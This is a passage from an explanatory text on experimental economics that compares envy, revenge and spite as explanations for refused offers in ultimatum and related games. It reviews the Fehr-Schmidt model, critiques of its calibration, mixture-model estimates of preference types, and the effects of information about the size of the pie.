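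Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe combine both kinds of motive in one model. They represent morality as a habit of asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way, and they add this to the Fehr-Schmidt function:

utility = (1 − κ) × own payoff − α × amount behind − β × amount ahead + κ × own payoff if the other acted the same way

Here κ (kappa) runs from 0, for someone who never asks the question, to 1, for someone who considers only the question and inequality. To make the question meaningful, people choose an offer and a minimum demand before they know their role. Anyone who demands more than they would offer does badly by the moral standard, because two such people would always refuse each other's offers and earn nothing.

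For someone whose own offer is at least as high as their demand, the last term does not depend on the demand. If utility is also proportional to money, they refuse a share s below one half when

s < α/(1 − κ + 2α)

This is the Fehr-Schmidt rule with α/(1 − κ) in place of α. Someone with α = 0.25 and κ = 0.5 therefore refuses the same offers as someone with α = 0.5 and no moral concern. Moral concern strengthens the effect of envy because a person who cares about the hypothetical payoff puts less weight on the money on offer, so refusing it feels like less of a loss. Without envy (α = 0), a person with κ below 1 accepts every positive offer.

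Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe conclude that spite, their word for a positive α, drives refusals. They leave reciprocity out of the model, so a refusal made out of revenge would also appear as a positive α. Their result shows that this kind of moral reasoning cannot cause refusals by itself, but not that envy causes them.

They also estimated the model with data that van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) had collected at Tilburg University, mostly from students. The 96 people whose data they used had played 18 games, including six ultimatum games, and fell into three groups.

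| Share of people | α | β | κ | Predicted gift as dictator | Predicted smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 38% | 1% |
| 33% | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.22 | 10% | Any |
| 38% | 0.28 | −0.30 | 0.19 | 0% | 3% |

People in the largest group dislike being behind and like being ahead, which is the pattern of unconditional spite. However, the predictions in the last column are far too low, so this pattern supports the third view less strongly than it seems to. Across individuals, the average predicted demand was about 3% of the sum, compared with 33% in an experiment by Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2014).

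The researchers offer several explanations for the gap, including that people are kinder before they know their role. In one ultimatum, the responder could accept 15 while the proposer got 85, or refuse and leave each with 10. In the original Fehr-Schmidt model, anyone with an α above 0.07 would refuse, yet 81% of people accepted. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe treat their predictions as qualitative, and the size of the spiteful group should be treated with the same caution.

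### The dispute over the Fehr-Schmidt numbers

When many explanations fit the same refusals, a model can gain support by explaining several games with one set of parameter values. Fehr and Schmidt claimed that their calibration did this, but Shaked (2005) argued in his pamphlet *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* that it did not.

Shaked's main complaint is that the ultimatum data don't determine the parameters precisely enough. An offer of half shows only that the proposer's β is at least 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt gave all such proposers, 40% of the population, a β of 0.6. Shaked shows that two of their later results depend on this choice.

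- In the game where five responders compete, a proposer with a β above 5/6 would offer half despite the competition. With a β of 0.6, no proposer does so, and the model predicts a competitive outcome in 83% of groups. With a β of 0.84, which fits the ultimatum data equally well, the figure falls to 50%.
- In the public good game with punishment, the model needs some people who both contribute and punish free riders. Given the return in that experiment, they must have a β of at least 0.6. With a β of 0.59, the model has no such people and cannot explain the cooperation.

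In Shaked's view, these two experiments therefore helped to determine β, so they could no longer test it. He makes the same objection to the assumption that envious people also feel the most guilt. Fehr and Schmidt's ultimatum data could not have supported this assumption, because responders who receive low offers reveal only their α and proposers reveal only their β. The data also did not show how the same person played in both roles. He thinks that Fehr and Schmidt took the assumption from the punishment experiment and then used it to explain that same experiment.

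Shaked also objects to how Fehr and Schmidt's claims grew. In 1999 they called their test crude, but in a later survey they described the predictions as quantitatively accurate across many games. In a 2004 paper they wrote that they had used dictator games in the calibration and had applied the result to gift-exchange games, although the 1999 paper did neither. Binmore later joined Shaked in the criticism, which Fehr and Schmidt rejected.

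Their best defence is the modest aim of the original paper. They asked whether a distribution of α and β that fits the ultimatum game could also fit other games, and a single example is enough to show that it could. The model could have failed this test, because there might have been no such distribution. But the example shows only that the model can fit all these games at once, not that 40% of people have a β of 0.6 or that 10% have an α of 4. Shaked says that he is not trying to refute inequity aversion, and his criticism of the numbers leaves open whether the motive is real.

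Later work gives some independent support to the averages. Bellemare and colleagues estimated that young, highly educated Dutch people dislike being ahead about as much, on average, as Fehr and Schmidt had assumed. The two sets of figures for dislike of being behind agree when the gap in payoffs is small but differ when it is large. Bellemare and colleagues' prediction of dictator gifts is also a better test than the 1999 comparison, because they estimated the preferences without using the gifts.

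*A Choice Prediction Competition for Social Preferences in Simple Extensive Form Games* describes a stricter procedure. The organisers drew games at random, published the results of one experiment so that researchers could fit their models, and judged the predictions on a second experiment with new games. Random selection prevents researchers from picking games that suit their theory. Of the simple models the paper compares on the first experiment, the best assumes that people switch between several rules, such as maximising their own payoff, maximising the joint payoff and making the outcome fairer. If people do switch rules, a single α for each person summarises several different ways of choosing.

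### Why more behaviour would not be enough

Better tests can rule out particular models, but they cannot remove the need for assumptions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that behaviour alone never determines what an agent wants if the agent might be irrational. They wrote about machines that learn human preferences by watching people, but the proof applies to any observer.

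They divide an agent into a reward function, which records how much it values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases. They then suppose that the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation. Even so, any reward function fits this behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the rewards and produces the same behaviour.

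Consider a responder who always refuses 2 out of 10 and always accepts 5. At least four accounts fit:

- The responder likes money, dislikes being behind and chooses sensibly.
- The responder wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- The responder values refusing 2 and accepting 5 for their own sake.
- The responder wants to lose money and fall behind, and always chooses the option they like least.

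Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation, does not rule out the last three accounts, although most people would dismiss them as needlessly strange. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the second and third accounts are about as simple as any account can be, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour. The fourth is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses the preferences and the way of choosing. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of a person would be longer because it would also have to describe human biases in detail.

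The result is more troubling than the confusion of α with θ. An observer can separate α from θ by changing the provocation, but no new situation helps here, because the observer already knows the behaviour in all of them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the two authors, compares this with rival scientific theories that make identical predictions, so that either theory will do for prediction. A negotiator who wants only to predict the next refusal can likewise ignore the problem. But the choice does matter for preferences, as the post goes on to discuss. A negotiator who wants to know whether the counterparty is hostile, or what would satisfy it, has to choose between accounts that predict the same refusals.

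Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the task is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so they must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. A few such assumptions, combined with enough data, might be sufficient. Models of bargaining already rely on several assumptions of this kind, most of which are open to doubt.

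| Assumption | What it excludes | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| People usually choose what they prefer, and their mistakes are random | Consistent misunderstanding, or choosing the worst option | A third of Dutch responders refused €7 out of €10 |
| Utility depends on the two payoffs in a fixed way, with equality as the standard | Refusing on principle, or comparing oneself with someone else | Teachers' unions compare their wages with those in other districts |
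| Expectations are correct, or match what people say | Mistaken optimism, or answers that depend on the question | Proposers' estimates changed with the wording |
| People treat a single encounter as a single encounter | Habits from repeated dealings | Responders refuse more often under time pressure |
| A person has the same preferences in every role and game | Switching rules from one game to the next | Dutch responders minded being behind more than proposers did |
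| In models with reciprocity, the analyst knows what counts as misbehaviour | Private standards of fairness | People's minimum standards may differ |

Researchers can test some of these assumptions if they accept the others. Bellemare and colleagues tested the fifth and rejected the hypothesis that proposers and responders have the same preferences. Choices cannot test the first assumption, because every test that uses choices depends on it. A responder who always chose the opposite of what they wanted would look like a consistent person with the opposite preferences.

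## Can experiments and statistical fits tell the motives apart?

An observer who is willing to assume that people mostly choose what they prefer can look for choices on which the motives disagree. Suppose that three counterparties behave as the extended model describes, with θ lowering w after a provocation:

- The envious counterparty has α = 1, θ = 0 and β = 0.3.
- The vengeful counterparty has α = 0, θ = 1 and β = 0.3.
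- The spiteful counterparty has w = −1 in all circumstances.

When a proposer could have offered half but offers less, all three have a w of −1 and refuse any share below one third, so these refusals do not distinguish them.

Two other choices separate the three motives. In the first, a computer picks an offer of 3 out of 10 at random, and another person gets the remaining 7 if the counterparty accepts. In the second, nobody has provoked the counterparty, who has 6 while another person has 4. The counterparty can leave these amounts alone or pay 0.2 to destroy 1 of the other person's money, which leaves the counterparty with 5.8 and the other person with 3. The table gives the utilities.

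| Option | Envious | Vengeful | Spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 3 out of 10 from a proposer who could have offered 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Accept 3 out of 10 from a computer | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Keep (6, 4) | 5.4 | 5.4 | 8 |
| Burn, leaving (5.8, 3) | 4.96 | 4.96 | 8.6 |

Refusing an offer leaves both players with 0, so only the vengeful counterparty accepts the computer's offer. Only the spiteful one burns the other player's money. A counterparty who refuses the computer's offer but doesn't burn money must be the envious one.

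The computer's offer tests for envy only if a real person receives the other 7. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability and anger* reports that responders refuse significantly less often when they believe they are playing against a computer. But a responder who faces only a machine has no greedy proposer to punish and no richer person to envy, so the absence of either motive could explain the drop.

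### The four cells

Each choice reveals something about w in one of four situations.

| Situation | Envious | Vengeful | Spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind, unprovoked | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Behind, provoked | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ahead, unprovoked | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1 |
| Ahead, provoked | 0.3 | −0.7 | −1 |

Low offers in the ultimatum game belong to the second row, the only row where all three counterparties have the same w. The third row is the most useful for detecting unconditional spite, because neither envy nor revenge can make w negative there.

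That test works only if the observer knows that the counterparty does not feel wronged. After an insult, the vengeful counterparty also burns money while ahead, because its w has fallen to −0.7. A person who is both envious and vengeful, with α = 1 and θ = 1, would refuse the computer's offer and, after an insult, burn money, as the spiteful counterparty does.

Most people probably have a mixture of motives, so the observer needs to find the points at which their choices change. Someone with α = 0.5 and θ = 0.5 insists on one third from a proposer who could have offered half, but accepts anything above one quarter from a computer. The one-quarter threshold gives α and the one-third threshold gives α + θ, so the observer can subtract to find θ. Varying the price of burning gives w when the person is ahead. The fourth row tests the model, because w after an insult should equal β − θ. If it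 does not, provocation affects people differently when they are ahead, and a single θ is too simple.

Whether a party burns also depends on the price of burning. At 0.2 per unit, only a party with w below −0.25 burns, but at 0.05 per unit, w below about −0.05 is enough.

### From choices to estimates

People make mistakes, so an observer can't rely on one choice in each situation. In the logit model, the probability of burning is

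1 / (1 + exp(−D/λ))

where D is the utility of burning minus the utility of keeping, and λ again measures the noise. D is 0.6 for the spiteful counterparty and −0.44 for the other two. With λ = 1, the spiteful counterparty burns with a probability of 0.65, and the others burn by mistake with a probability of 0.39.

The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability that someone with those values would make the choices the observer saw. If mistakes are independent, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of each choice. For example, if a counterparty refuses an offer of 3 out of 10 from a person, refuses the same offer from a computer, and then burns money, the likelihood is the product of those three choices' probabilities.

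| Observed choice | Envious | Vengeful | Spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the person's offer | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Refuses the computer's offer | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Burns | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Likelihood of all three | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

The counterparty refused the computer's offer, which almost rules out pure revenge. Spite fits best, but only about 1.6 times as well as envy. If the counterparty had five chances to burn and took them all, spite would fit about 12 times as well as envy.

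In practice, researchers use a computer to search for the values of α, β, θ and λ that maximize the likelihood, rather than comparing three ready-made characters. The precision of the estimates depends on which choices people faced. Refusals of low offers, for example, contain no information about β.

Even the right kind of choice may not identify w if its price never changes. In the choice between (6, 4) and (5.8, 3), D equals −0.2 − 0.8w, and the probability of burning depends only on D/λ. That ratio is 0.6 both for w = −1 with λ = 1 and for w = −0.625 with λ = 0.5, so the two pairs fit any number of repetitions equally well. Choices at other prices distinguish them, because the price at which a party is indifferent doesn't depend on λ. It is 0.5 per unit destroyed for w = −1 and 0.38 for w = −0.625.

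The prices also need to fall both above and below the price at which the party is indifferent. If a party burns at every price on offer, the likelihood keeps rising as w falls, and the search never settles on a value. Free burning is the most sensitive test, but it is hard to interpret because a selfish party has nothing to gain or lose by it and, in the logit model, burns half the time.

All of this assumes that erratic choices come from errors in weighing the options. *The Econometric Modelling of Social Preferences* (Conte and Moffatt, 2010) compares this approach with two others. In a random behavioural model, people work out the best choice and then miss it slightly. In a random preference model, they choose without error, but their preferences fluctuate.

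The difference matters for a party that burns in 39% of cases at a price of 0.2. In the logit model, it could have a steady, benevolent w of 0.3 and often burn by mistake. In a random preference model, its w falls below −0.25 in 39% of cases, so it really is hostile when it burns. Random preference models have trouble with choices that no preference in the model can justify, such as refusing an offer when refusal costs both sides 2. According to Conte and Moffatt, researchers usually respond by adding another source of error.

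### Individuals, averages and types

Researchers can fit the parameters to each person separately, to everyone at once or to a few groups. Separate fits preserve every difference between people, but they need a lot of data. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) tested this in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* with simulated people who made 117 choices each. Even when the model was correct, separate estimates of a selfish person's w when behind were typically off by about 0.16. Pooling the choices of 20 identical people reduced the typical error to about 0.03.

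Separate fits did much worse when mistakes carried over from one choice to the next. When the carry-over was strong, the estimates for a selfish person averaged about 2 instead of 0. If a counterparty burns five times because of one misunderstanding, the five burns provide little more evidence than one, but the likelihood treats them as five independent observations.

Fitting one set of parameters to everyone averages out noise but also hides minorities. If nine people are mildly generous and one is spiteful, the average w can be positive, and the model then treats the spiteful person's choices as a generous person's mistakes.

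A finite mixture model is a compromise. It assumes that the population consists of a few types, each with its own parameters, and that the researcher does not know who belongs to which. The likelihood of one person's choices is then an average over the types, weighted by how common each type is. For the counterparty in the table, it is

0.21 × share envious + 0.01 × share vengeful + 0.35 × share spiteful

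The computer estimates the shares and the parameters together. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular person belongs to each type, which is that type's term in the sum divided by the total.

The rarity of a type can outweigh the evidence from a person's choices. If envious people are ten times as common as spiteful ones, the counterparty who refused both offers and burned once is still about six times as likely to be envious as spiteful. After five burns, spite would be only slightly more likely than envy. Evidence that unconditional spite is rare should therefore make a negotiator slower to conclude that a counterparty has it.

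### Three types among Zurich students

Bruhin and colleagues designed an experiment that covers all four cells of the grid. In February 2010, 200 students in Zurich each made 117 choices between two divisions of money, and 174 of them returned in May to face the same choices again. The students played for real money with anonymous partners.

Of the 117 choices, 39 were dictator games, in which the other player had done nothing. The chooser was behind under both options in 13 of them, ahead under both in 13, and behind under one but ahead under the other in the remaining 13. The cost of changing the other's payoff varied from game to game, and in many games a chooser with w near 0 would be indifferent between the options. The choices could therefore distinguish selfish people from mildly generous or mildly hostile ones.

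The other 78 choices offered the same pairs of options after a kind or an unkind move. In one unkind case, the other player turned down a division that would have paid the chooser 590 and themselves 880. The chooser then had to pick between getting 450 while the other player got 1,020, and getting 210 while the other player got 720. Because the same two options also appeared without the unkind move, any difference in people's choices must come from the provocation. Here only someone with a w below −4 would punish, since the chooser loses 240 to take 300 from the other player, but other games made punishment much cheaper.

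The utility function is the extended model, except that a kind move raises w by γ (gamma), which measures positive reciprocity, the wish to reward kindness. Bruhin and colleagues write α for w itself when the chooser is behind, so their α has the opposite sign from Fehr and Schmidt's. The model allows any sign for α and β, so the fit could show unconditional spite if it existed.

Fourteen of the 174 students switched back and forth so often as the price rose that no constant w fit their choices. The researchers dropped them and analysed the remaining 160, though they report that including everyone gives similar results. If preferences fluctuate, some of these 14 may have been hostile only at times.

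The average student was mildly generous. In February, the pooled fit to all 160 students gave a w of 0.08 when they were behind and 0.26 when they were ahead, and an unkind move lowered w by only 0.04. But in some games up to 20% of students reduced the other's payoff, often at a cost to themselves. The pooled fit could account for these choices only as mistakes.

The researchers then fitted mixtures of two, three and four types, without deciding in advance what the types would be like. They preferred the three-type model because it sorted people most cleanly relative to its improvement in fit, and because its preference estimates changed least between the two sessions. The table gives the results for February, with May in brackets.

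| | Strongly altruistic | Moderately altruistic | Averse to being behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 41% (36%) | 47% (54%) | 12% (10%) |
| w when behind | 0.16 (0.19) | 0.07 (0.06) | −0.44 (−0.33) |
| w when ahead | 0.46 (0.49) | 0.13 (0.10) | −0.15 (−0.05) |
| Change in w after a kind move | 0.15 (0.10) | 0.00 (−0.01) | 0.17 (−0.03) |
| Change in w after an unkind move | −0.05 (−0.08) | −0.03 (−0.02) | −0.08 (−0.02) |

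The method found no purely selfish type, although simulations showed that it would have detected one. It also found no type that was clearly hostile in every situation. The third type is envious. Bruhin and colleagues report that it would pay 78 cents to take a dollar from someone richer, but their formula gives about 30 cents for a w of −0.44, so they seem to have dropped a minus sign.

Whether some members of this type are also spiteful depends on their w when ahead. The estimate is negative in both sessions, but not significantly. The February estimate is so imprecise that a w of −0.4 is also compatible with the data. The May estimate is more precise and makes an average below about −0.15 unlikely. A few members could still be spiteful if others are kind when ahead, since w is an average across the type, and the type had only 16 members in May.

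The separate fits help here, despite their noise. Levine's spiteful type, a fifth of the population, would have a w of about −2.2 towards an average stranger. In the February fits, one student had a w of −1.98 when ahead, but in May the lowest such w for any of the 160 students was −0.41.

The mixture model could have missed a very small spiteful type. If 1% of people were unconditionally spiteful, a sample of 160 would contain one or two of them, too few to form a type of their own. Adding a fourth type to the model split the moderate altruists in two rather than revealing a spiteful type, and the results changed markedly between sessions.

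### Stability and prediction

Overall, 76% of students belonged to the same type in both sessions. The envious type was the least stable. Of its 19 members in February, 9 were still in it in May, 8 had become moderate altruists and 2 strong altruists. A negotiator who had correctly identified the envious students in February would have been wrong about roughly half of them in May.

In the second session, the students also played ten trust games and two games with rewards and punishments. Bruhin and colleagues used the types to predict each student's choices in these games. The table shows how much of the variation in behaviour different kinds of information explained. Every row after the first also includes the background facts from the first row.

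| Information used | Trust games | Reward and punishment games |
|---|---|---|
| Personality, cognitive ability and background | 6% | 4% |
| Plus the person's type | 35% | 27% |
| Plus the person's own estimates, without the type | 34% | 25% |
| Plus both | 37% | 30% |

Three types predicted about as well as 160 separate sets of parameters, which suggests that much of the detail in the separate fits was noise. Even so, most of the variation remained unexplained.

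The errors in these predictions are informative about spite. A student in the trust games could pay to give 900 to a player who had trusted them. The estimates implied that the envious type would do so only by mistake, but when the cost was low or moderate, they did it about as often as the moderate altruists. In the other two games, students could pay 10 to take 100 from a player, which is worthwhile for anyone with a w below −0.11. The model predicted that the envious type would punish whatever the player had done, but they punished significantly only after an unkind move. They were not hostile to everyone, although kind treatment may have kept some of them from doing harm.

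Both altruistic types also punished unkind moves, which the estimates had ruled out. A strong altruist with the type's average w of 0.19 when behind would punish at that price only if θ were above 0.30, but the estimated θ was 0.08. A moderate altruist would need a θ above 0.17, but the estimate was 0.02.

One likely reason is that the original provocations were mild. The researchers asked students to rate some of the moves from 1 (very unkind) to 5 (very kind). The unkind moves averaged between 2.1 and 2.8, while several kind ones averaged above 4.7. By contrast, in one of the punishment games, the other player could turn down an equal split of 600 each and take 900, leaving 300. Bruhin and colleagues think such a plainly unfair act may provoke a stronger response, and suggest measuring how unkind each act seems to the person it affects.

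If so, the small θ in their main results does not show that revenge is a weak motive. Treating θ as a fixed trait would also be risky, because a negotiator who measured it after a minor slight would badly underestimate the reaction to a serious one.

### Counting the spiteful

Kerschbamer's equality equivalence test (2015) is another way to count types. It sorts people by their pattern of choices in two-person dictator games, without needing to estimate their parameters. Revenge plays no part because nobody has provoked the chooser. The test can also separate people who value the other's payoff negatively only when they are behind from those who do so when ahead as well.

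Bruhin and colleagues report that the behaviour of one of 92 Austrian students (1%) was consistent with spite, a result compatible with a true share of up to about 6%. Of the students, 9% showed strong inequity aversion, 11% weak inequity aversion, and 49% behaved as selfish people would.

These labels overlap, because some choices fit more than one type. When Bruhin and colleagues translated the results into their own types, about 32% of the students were strong altruists, 30% were moderate altruists and 5% were averse to being behind. Many students classed as selfish under one set of labels must have been classed as mildly altruistic under the other. Someone who will help or harm others only at a very low price is close to the border of the selfish type.

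Studies that fix the types in advance find more hostility. Iriberri and Rey-Biel asked students to choose among three divisions of money and sorted them into four types, including a competitive one. In the versions closest to the Zurich experiment, 10% were competitive in their 2011 study and 17% in their 2013 study. Bruhin and colleagues match this type with their own envious one. Because none of the four types described people who are hostile only when behind, the competitive group may contain both envious and spiteful people. The figures are therefore better read as an upper limit on spite in those samples than as an estimate.

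Students may not be typical either. In a study of 3,500 people in Germany, Kerschbamer and Müller (2017) used the same approach and found that about two thirds disliked both being behind and being ahead. No such type emerged among the students in Zurich, who could never choose an equal split and may have cared less about equality as a result. Güth, Huck and Müller (2001) found that 71% of proposers chose an even division of 10 each over one of 17 and 3, but only 33% chose a division of 9 for themselves and 11 for the responder over the same alternative. People who dislike being ahead are not unconditionally spiteful, so the German figures suggest that spite is a minority motive outside universities too.

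### Refusals that hurt only the responder

Envy, revenge and spite can explain a refusal only if the refusal costs the proposer something. In the impunity game, a responder who refuses gets nothing, but the proposer still keeps their share. Yamagishi and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, found that 30–40% of responders still refused unfair offers in this game, compared with 60–70% in the ordinary ultimatum game. The rate was similar in a private version, where a refusal could not convey the responder's anger to the proposer.

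None of the three counterparties would refuse in this game. If the offer is 3 out of 10, a party with w = −1 gets a utility of −1 from accepting and −7 from refusing, because the proposer keeps 7 either way. For any w, refusing this offer changes utility by −3(1 − w), so a party with w below 1 does better by accepting, however hostile it is.

Suppose that 65% refuse in the ultimatum game and 35% in the impunity game, the midpoints of the two ranges. If those 35% would refuse in either game, only the other 30% refuse because it hurts the proposer, which is a little under half of the ultimatum game refusals. A fit that ignores this will overestimate hostility. With an offer of 2 out of 10 and λ = 1, a refusal rate of 65% implies that α + θ is 0.44. Excluding the people who would refuse in either game, the rate is 46% and α + θ falls to 0.31.

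The 30% is a rough upper limit on how many people are spiteful enough to refuse such an offer and have no other reason to do so. It includes the envious and the vengeful, so probably far fewer people are unconditionally spiteful. But people who refuse in both games may also be spiteful, and neither game would reveal it.

Yamagishi and colleagues explain the refusals by treating emotion as a commitment. In their account, anger or disgust makes people ignore the immediate consequences and act consistently, which preserves their integrity and over time earns them a reputation for not accepting bad treatment. An audience also seems to matter, since *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* (2012) found that people refused less often in private than in public, though some still refused in private. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes of Fairness-Related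 Decision Making* also found a gap between the two games, with responders refusing unfair offers more often when doing so cost the proposer money.

*Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* (Yamagishi et al., 2012) compared people's refusals with their choices in dictator, trust and prisoner's dilemma games. People who refused unfair offers were neither more nor less generous, trustworthy or cooperative than those who accepted. When questioned afterwards, those who refused gave answers suggesting that they had turned down the offers to avoid having an inferior status imposed on them.

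If unconditional spite caused most refusals, the people who refused should have given less as dictators and returned less when trusted. If most refusals came from people who dislike inequality in both directions, as in Fehr and Schmidt's calibration, the refusers should have given more. The lack of correlation counts against both explanations, unless the refusers included enough spiteful and inequality-averse people for their differences to cancel out.

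## Do the estimates hold when stakes, information or the opponent change?

An estimate of α, β or θ helps a negotiator only if it predicts what the counterparty will do in the next bargain, which will differ from the one that produced the estimate. The new setting may change the counterparty's preferences, in which case the old estimate may be worthless. If it changes only the counterparty's beliefs, the negotiator can keep the estimate and correct for the new beliefs. A prediction can also fail when neither has changed, because a formula that fits a person's choices at one range of payoffs may fit badly at another.

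### One person in four games

Fehr and Schmidt compared different groups of people playing different games. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, had the same 72 people at Royal Holloway, University of London, play four:

- An ultimatum game over £20, in which responders stated which of the 21 possible offers they would accept.
- A modified dictator game, with 21 choices between keeping £20 while the other got nothing and an equal outcome that ranged from £0 each to £20 each.
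- A prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first. Both got £14 if both cooperated and £10 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got £7 and the other £17.
- A public good game for two, in which each player had £10 and every pound contributed paid 70p to both.

Everyone played both roles where there were two, and nobody learned what others had chosen until the end.

The ultimatum game gave each person's α. Someone who refused £6 but accepted £7 was presumably indifferent at about £6.50, which implies an α of 0.93. The dictator game gave β. Someone who chose £20 for themselves over £10 each, but chose £11 each over the £20, has a β of about 0.48. Unlike an ultimatum offer, this choice does not depend on what the person expects the other to accept.

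Blanco and colleagues analysed the 61 people whose answers had a clear switching point. The distribution of α was close to the one Fehr and Schmidt had assumed, and β was somewhat higher. But the two parameters were unrelated across individuals, and 23 people had a β above their α, which Fehr and Schmidt's model rules out.

The researchers then used each person's α and β to predict the other decisions.

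| Behaviour | Who should do it | Predicted total | Actual total | Did it, among those who should | Did it, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers half in the ultimatum game | β above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contributes nothing to the public good | β below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperates as first mover | α below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Returns the first mover's cooperation | β above 0.3 | 41 | 23 | 19 of 41 | 4 of 20 |

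In the first three rows, the predicted and actual totals do not differ significantly, but the people predicted to behave in a certain way were not significantly more likely to do so than the rest. The totals can still match because they don't depend on who does what. In the last row, the model gets the total badly wrong, but β helps predict who will cooperate.

Blanco and colleagues suggest that the formula captures different motives in different games, and that a person who has one of these motives strongly need not have the others. People who demanded more as responders also offered more as proposers, probably because they expected others to be as demanding as themselves, so an observer could mistake those offers for kindness.

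Noise must account for some of the weak links, since people made only one decision in several of the roles. When the researchers fitted a single α and β to the whole group, they got 0.91 and 0.38, close to Fehr and Schmidt's averages of 0.85 and 0.315. But the fitted noise was so large that a person would choose an option worth £10 more in utility only 68% of the time. Part of that noise reflects differences between people, which a single pair of parameters cannot represent.

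The data contain little sign of unconditional spite. Six people preferred £20 for themselves and nothing for the other to £20 each, which denied the other £20 at no gain to themselves. But a selfish person is indifferent between those outcomes, and another five people chose the equal outcome only when it gave them the full £20. If all eleven were selfish and chose at random, one would expect a split of six to five. There were also eleven people who offered less than half, never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and contributed little or nothing. They accepted lower offers than everyone else, whereas spiteful people would have demanded higher ones.

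### When the responder does not know the size of the pie

In most experiments the responder knows how much there is to divide. Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023) point out in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* that real sellers rarely know what a buyer is willing to pay. When the responder doesn't know the total, a refusal depends on the share the responder believes is on offer.

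If a responder refuses an offer of 3 and regards it as a provocation, the extended model's refusal rule gives a different bound for each belief about the size of the pie.

| What the responder believes about the pie | α + θ must exceed |
|---|---|
| It is 10 | 0.75 |
| It is 10 or 20, with equal probability | 0.33 |
| It is 20 | 0.21 |

A proposer who knows that the pie is 10 will overestimate the responder's hostility from a rejection if the responder suspects that the pie is 20. The proposer may underestimate hostility from an acceptance if the responder thinks the pie is smaller than it is. If the pie is 20 and the responder thinks it is 6, an offer of 3 looks to the responder like an equal split. The proposer would conclude from an acceptance that α + θ is below 0.21, although even a very hostile responder would have accepted.

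Mitzkewitz and Nagel (1993), reprinted in Mitzkewitz's *Theories of Bounded and Unbounded Rationality in Games of Conflict and Coordination* (2018), tested experimentally how much such beliefs matter. A die roll set the value of the pie from 1 to 6, and only the proposer knew the result. Proposers named the responder's amount in the offer game and their own amount in the demand game, where the responder got whatever was left. Each of the 160 subjects from the University of Bonn played one version for eight rounds against changing opponents.

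A demand of 5.5 is possible only with a pie of 6, so it leaves the responder with 0.5, the same as an offer of 0.5. Responders accepted the offer 51% of the time and the demand 24% of the time. They also accepted a demand of 4.5 less often than the offer, although that demand left them at least 0.5. The large demands were certainly unequal, but the offer might have been half of a pie of 1.

The same preferences can produce both responses. In the offer game, about half of all offers of 0.5 came from a pie of 1, and the average pie for those offers was 2.3. A responder who knew this would expect to end up 1.3 behind the proposer, and would refuse only if α + θ were above 0.39. A demand of 5.5 leaves the responder 5 behind, so they would refuse it if α + θ were above 0.1. Someone with α + θ = 0.25 would therefore accept the offer and refuse the demand.

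Proposers took advantage of responders not knowing the size of the pie. In the offer game, 55% offered half when the pie was 2, but only 14% did when it was 6. The most common offer for a pie of 4, 5 or 6 was 2, which means many proposers with a pie of 5 or 6 offered half of what a pie of 4 would be worth. In the demand game, proposers claimed the entire pie in 30% of cases, compared with 0.9% in the offer game. They typically claimed all of a pie of 1, 2 or 3 and demanded 3 from anything larger, so a responder who saw a demand of 3 could not tell whether the proposer was claiming half of a pie of 6 or all of a pie of 3.

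Güth, Huck and Ockenfels (1996), in *Two-level ultimatum bargaining with incomplete information*, found a similar disguise in a three-player game. Most proposers with a large pie offered the other two players two thirds of the small pie, which would have been fair if the pie had been small. An offer that looks equal is therefore weak evidence of guilt when the proposer can hide the size of the pie.

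Two fully informed sides may still disagree about what counts as an equal split. In the experiment with chips of unequal value, Kagel, Kim and Moser (*Fairness in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Information and Asymmetric Payoffs*, 1996) found that offers generally reflected a self-serving definition of fairness. A party can insist on equal chips or on equal money, whichever favours it, without wishing the other side any harm.

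Huang and colleagues varied what buyers and sellers knew in one experiment with 374 subjects. The buyer valued a good at 70 or 90, and the seller could supply it at a cost of 10 or 30. Each side always knew its own value or cost. Subjects played 30 rounds with changing partners, and the buyer made a single offer in each round. The table shows results from the last ten rounds. The gap is the average difference between the buyer's share of the gains and the seller's, counting any round in which the buyer did not come out ahead as zero.

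| Who knows both numbers | Gap, in percentage points | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 10.2 | 11.8% |
| Only the seller | 20.1 | 11.1% |
| Only the buyer | 20.6 | 10.6% |
| Neither side | 25.0 | 13.9% |

The gap more than doubled, while the refusal rate barely changed. An observer who knew all the values would conclude that the uninformed sellers were much less envious, although all the subjects came from the same two university laboratories. Much of the change came from buyers. Buyers with a value of 90 offered 6.8 units less when only they knew both numbers than when the seller also knew them, which made them look like buyers with a value of 70.

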